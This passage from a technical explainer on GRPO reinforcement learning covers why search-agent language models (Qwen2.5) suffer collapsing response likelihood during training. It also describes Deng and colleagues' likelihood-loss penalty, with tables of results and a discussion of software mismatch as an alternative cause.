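| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, MATH | 11.72% | 12.66% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH | 26.96% | 28.48% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 41.14% | 41.94% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepScaleR | 37.80% | 39.60% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 33.88% | 36.30% |

Each benchmark counts equally in these averages, and one benchmark has only 30 problems, so a single extra correct answer there accounts for most of the improvement in the third row. The consistent direction is better evidence than the size of any one gain.

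### How search agents collapse

The problem is worse in models that learn to use a search engine. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, studied Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model writes a query, reads three passages from Wikipedia, searches again if needed and then answers. With GRPO, all four versions collapsed within 300 steps. The likelihood of correct responses changed in three phases.

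| Training steps | Likelihood of correct responses | Reward | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to about 60 | almost constant | rises | stable |
| 60 to 120 | falls slowly | rises | stable |
| after about 120 | falls sharply | starts to fall, then collapses | surges |

Judged by reward alone, training would have seemed to be going well until about step 120. The researchers also repeated the single-update test on questions with both correct and incorrect answers. Between steps 120 and 140, an update made the correct answers less likely for more than half of these questions.

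One cause is that wrong responses often begin well. By step 140, about 60% of them started with a search that found the same documents as a correct response. For example, two responses to a question about who won Australia's 2015 rugby league final made nearly identical searches. One answered "North Queensland Cowboys" and earned the reward, while the other answered "North Queensland" and did not.

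Suppose two of four responses are right, which gives advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. Suppose also that the same good query opens one right response and both wrong ones. If the responses are equally long, the net push on the query is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so it becomes less likely. Such accidents should average out over many samples if the query helps. But the model uses the same parameters for similar queries, so penalties on one wording can make the others less likely too.

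The other cause is that penalties affect unlikely tokens more strongly. An update changes a token's score in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. Penalising a token with a probability of 0.01 therefore lowers its score about ten times as much as penalising one with a probability of 0.9. As responses become less likely, the penalties grow stronger and lower the likelihood further, which Deng and colleagues call a death spiral. Search results make it worse because they are unlike the model's own writing and reduce the probability of whatever it writes next.

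Before training collapsed completely, the model began to write nonsense. When asked for the main character of *Green Eggs and Ham*, it produced a long string of unrelated words before it made a valid search. The text became less predictable and entropy rose sharply, which is the opposite of likelihood inflation. Training used both ordinary safeguards, clipping at 0.2 and a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, but neither prevented the collapse.

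### A penalty for losing likelihood

Deng and colleagues' remedy compares the current policy with the sampling policy. For each token $k$ in an action, such as a query or an answer, it calculates the loss of log-probability since sampling:

$$\Delta_k = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_k)}{\pi_\theta(y_k)}$$

This is the negative log of the importance ratio. If the sum over the whole action is positive, the method penalises every token that lost probability:

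$$\text{penalty} = \sum_k \max(0, \Delta_k) \quad \text{if } \sum_k \Delta_k > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Suppose the log-probabilities of an action's three tokens change by +0.1, −0.3 and −0.1. The action's log-probability has fallen by 0.3 overall, so the penalty applies, and it equals the sum of the two decreases, 0.4. If the first token had gained 0.5 instead, the action would have gained 0.1 overall and there would be no penalty. The method applies only to responses with an advantage of zero or more, so training can still make bad responses less likely.

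Like clipping, the penalty has no effect on the first update after sampling and restarts with each batch. Even so, in one 3-billion-parameter model, training collapsed at about step 200 without the penalty and about step 220 with a penalty weight of 0.01. With a weight of 0.2, it was still stable at step 500.

The next table shows average scores on seven sets of questions, where 1 would mean that every answer matched exactly.

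| Model | GRPO | With the penalty | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Base | 0.312 | 0.360 | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Base, weaker penalty on final answers | 0.312 | 0.440 | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.336 | 0.441 | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 0.350 | 0.480 | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.396 | 0.483 | 22.0% |

Deng and colleagues report a gain of 45.2% for the second row, but the scores in the table give 41%. The higher figure matches a baseline of 0.303, which comes from a model trained on a smaller set of questions. Much of the gain also arose because weakening the penalty on the final answer encouraged the model to search more than twice per question instead of once.

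The GRPO scores come from an earlier study's best models before collapse. This is fair because a collapsed model would perform far worse, but it means the comparison combines the penalty's direct effect with the benefit of longer training.

### Displacement or software mismatch?

Other researchers blame the collapse of search agents on small differences between the probabilities that the sampling and training programs compute. Deng and colleagues object that this mismatch doesn't explain why PPO remains comparatively stable in similar experiments. They also point out that the reward starts to fall before the final surge in the gradient, which suggests that the problem builds up gradually.

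The two explanations are compatible. Qi and colleagues found that software differences distort the importance ratio most for rare tokens. If displacement makes a model's responses less probable, more of their tokens become rare and the mismatch should do more harm. A penalty that keeps likelihood up would reduce both problems, so its success doesn't show which problem came first. A clearer test would be to run ordinary GRPO with sampling and training programs that compute identical probabilities, and check whether the likelihood of correct responses still falls.
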